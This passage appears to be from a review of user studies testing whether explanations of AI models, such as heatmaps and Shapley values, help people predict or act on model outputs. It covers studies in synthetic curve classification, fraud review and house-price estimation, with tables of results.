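Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using artificial heatmaps instead of Shapley values. They showed 200 people jagged curves, each with a peak or valley hidden among similar bumps. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether the hidden feature was a peak or a valley, and a heatmap indicated where to look. The highlighted area overlapped the feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

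| Overlap | Correct predictions | Drop from 100% overlap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – |
| 85% | 62.5% | 6.6 (−1.7 to 14.8) |
| 70% | 54.4% | 14.6 (7.0 to 22.2) |
| 55% | 52.5% | 16.5 (9.0 to 24.0) |

At 70% overlap, participants did little better than the 50% they would get by guessing. Reducing the overlap further made no meaningful difference, and the result for 85% is inconclusive. Correct heatmaps didn't help everyone. In the 100% group, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance.

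Earlier studies with images found no clear link between correctness scores and human performance. But as Baer and colleagues point out, these studies compared explanation methods that also differed in appearance and complexity, so they could have missed an effect of correctness.

The experiment also shows why clarity ratings are a weak measure of understanding. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants still said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. Participants' ratings correlated with performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. A fidelity measure that fails to predict clarity ratings, as in the Feedzai and Porto audit, could therefore still predict how well people understand the model.

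### Exact Shapley values in fraud review

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024), three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases. Some purchases came with explanations from TreeSHAP, which calculates exact Shapley values for decision trees. Others came with placebo explanations, which listed random features or irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Each condition covered 500 purchases.

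The main measure was the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It gives expensive purchases more weight and includes estimated long-term costs.

| Information shown with the transaction | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 s |
| Model score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 s |
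| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 s |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped. Poor approximation can't be the reason, because TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for its value function. The study had only three analysts, so the result may not hold for others. The analysts also worked through the conditions in stages, with explanations last, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

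The same analysts had taken part in an earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), whose results were more favourable to explanations. Explanations raised accuracy compared with the model score alone, but analysts were most accurate when they saw only the transaction data. Half of the transactions in that study were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one. Analysts could only accept or reject a transaction, whereas in their real work they can also refer it to a senior colleague. That study also counted all errors equally, whatever the transaction was worth.

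The Feedzai and Porto audit likewise offered only two choices and counted all errors equally. If an explanation prevented a few very expensive mistakes, the accuracy figures would barely change.

### Shapley explanations that made a difference

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) gives Shapley values to geometric shapes in an image instead of ordinary image regions. In a study, 43 people guessed what an image showed from its explanation. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, which scores regions, and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that doesn't use Shapley values. The form of an explanation can therefore affect how well people interpret it. But an explanation can score well on this task by making the object recognisable, even if the model relies on the background.

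Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, found a benefit for actual decisions. In their preregistered experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI used six features, but the researchers labelled two of them only "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so participants could not interpret them.

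The AI's prediction alone reduced participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points (95% interval 5.50 to 6.42). With ordinary SHAP values added, the reduction was 5.88 points (5.47 to 6.28), so the SHAP values did not help. A third group saw the same SHAP values with some features highlighted, and their error fell by 6.94 points (6.50 to 7.38).

The highlights came from the Shapley formula with a different value function. It measures how much the model's output would improve the decision of an ideal decision-maker who already knows a typical human guess, rather than the output itself. The highlights therefore show the features through which the AI adds information that people lack. The gain came from changing the quantity explained and did not require more accurate estimates of ordinary Shapley values.

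Guo and colleagues designed the task so that the AI had such information, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. With a second AI that used only the four understandable features, SHAP values with highlights reduced the error by just 5.31 points (4.80 to 5.83), although both AIs were about equally accurate. Participants also read in the interface that the highlights marked information the AI could add to human judgement, and this message may simply have encouraged them to trust the AI's prediction more. A control group that saw the same message with randomly chosen highlights would show whether the choice of features mattered.
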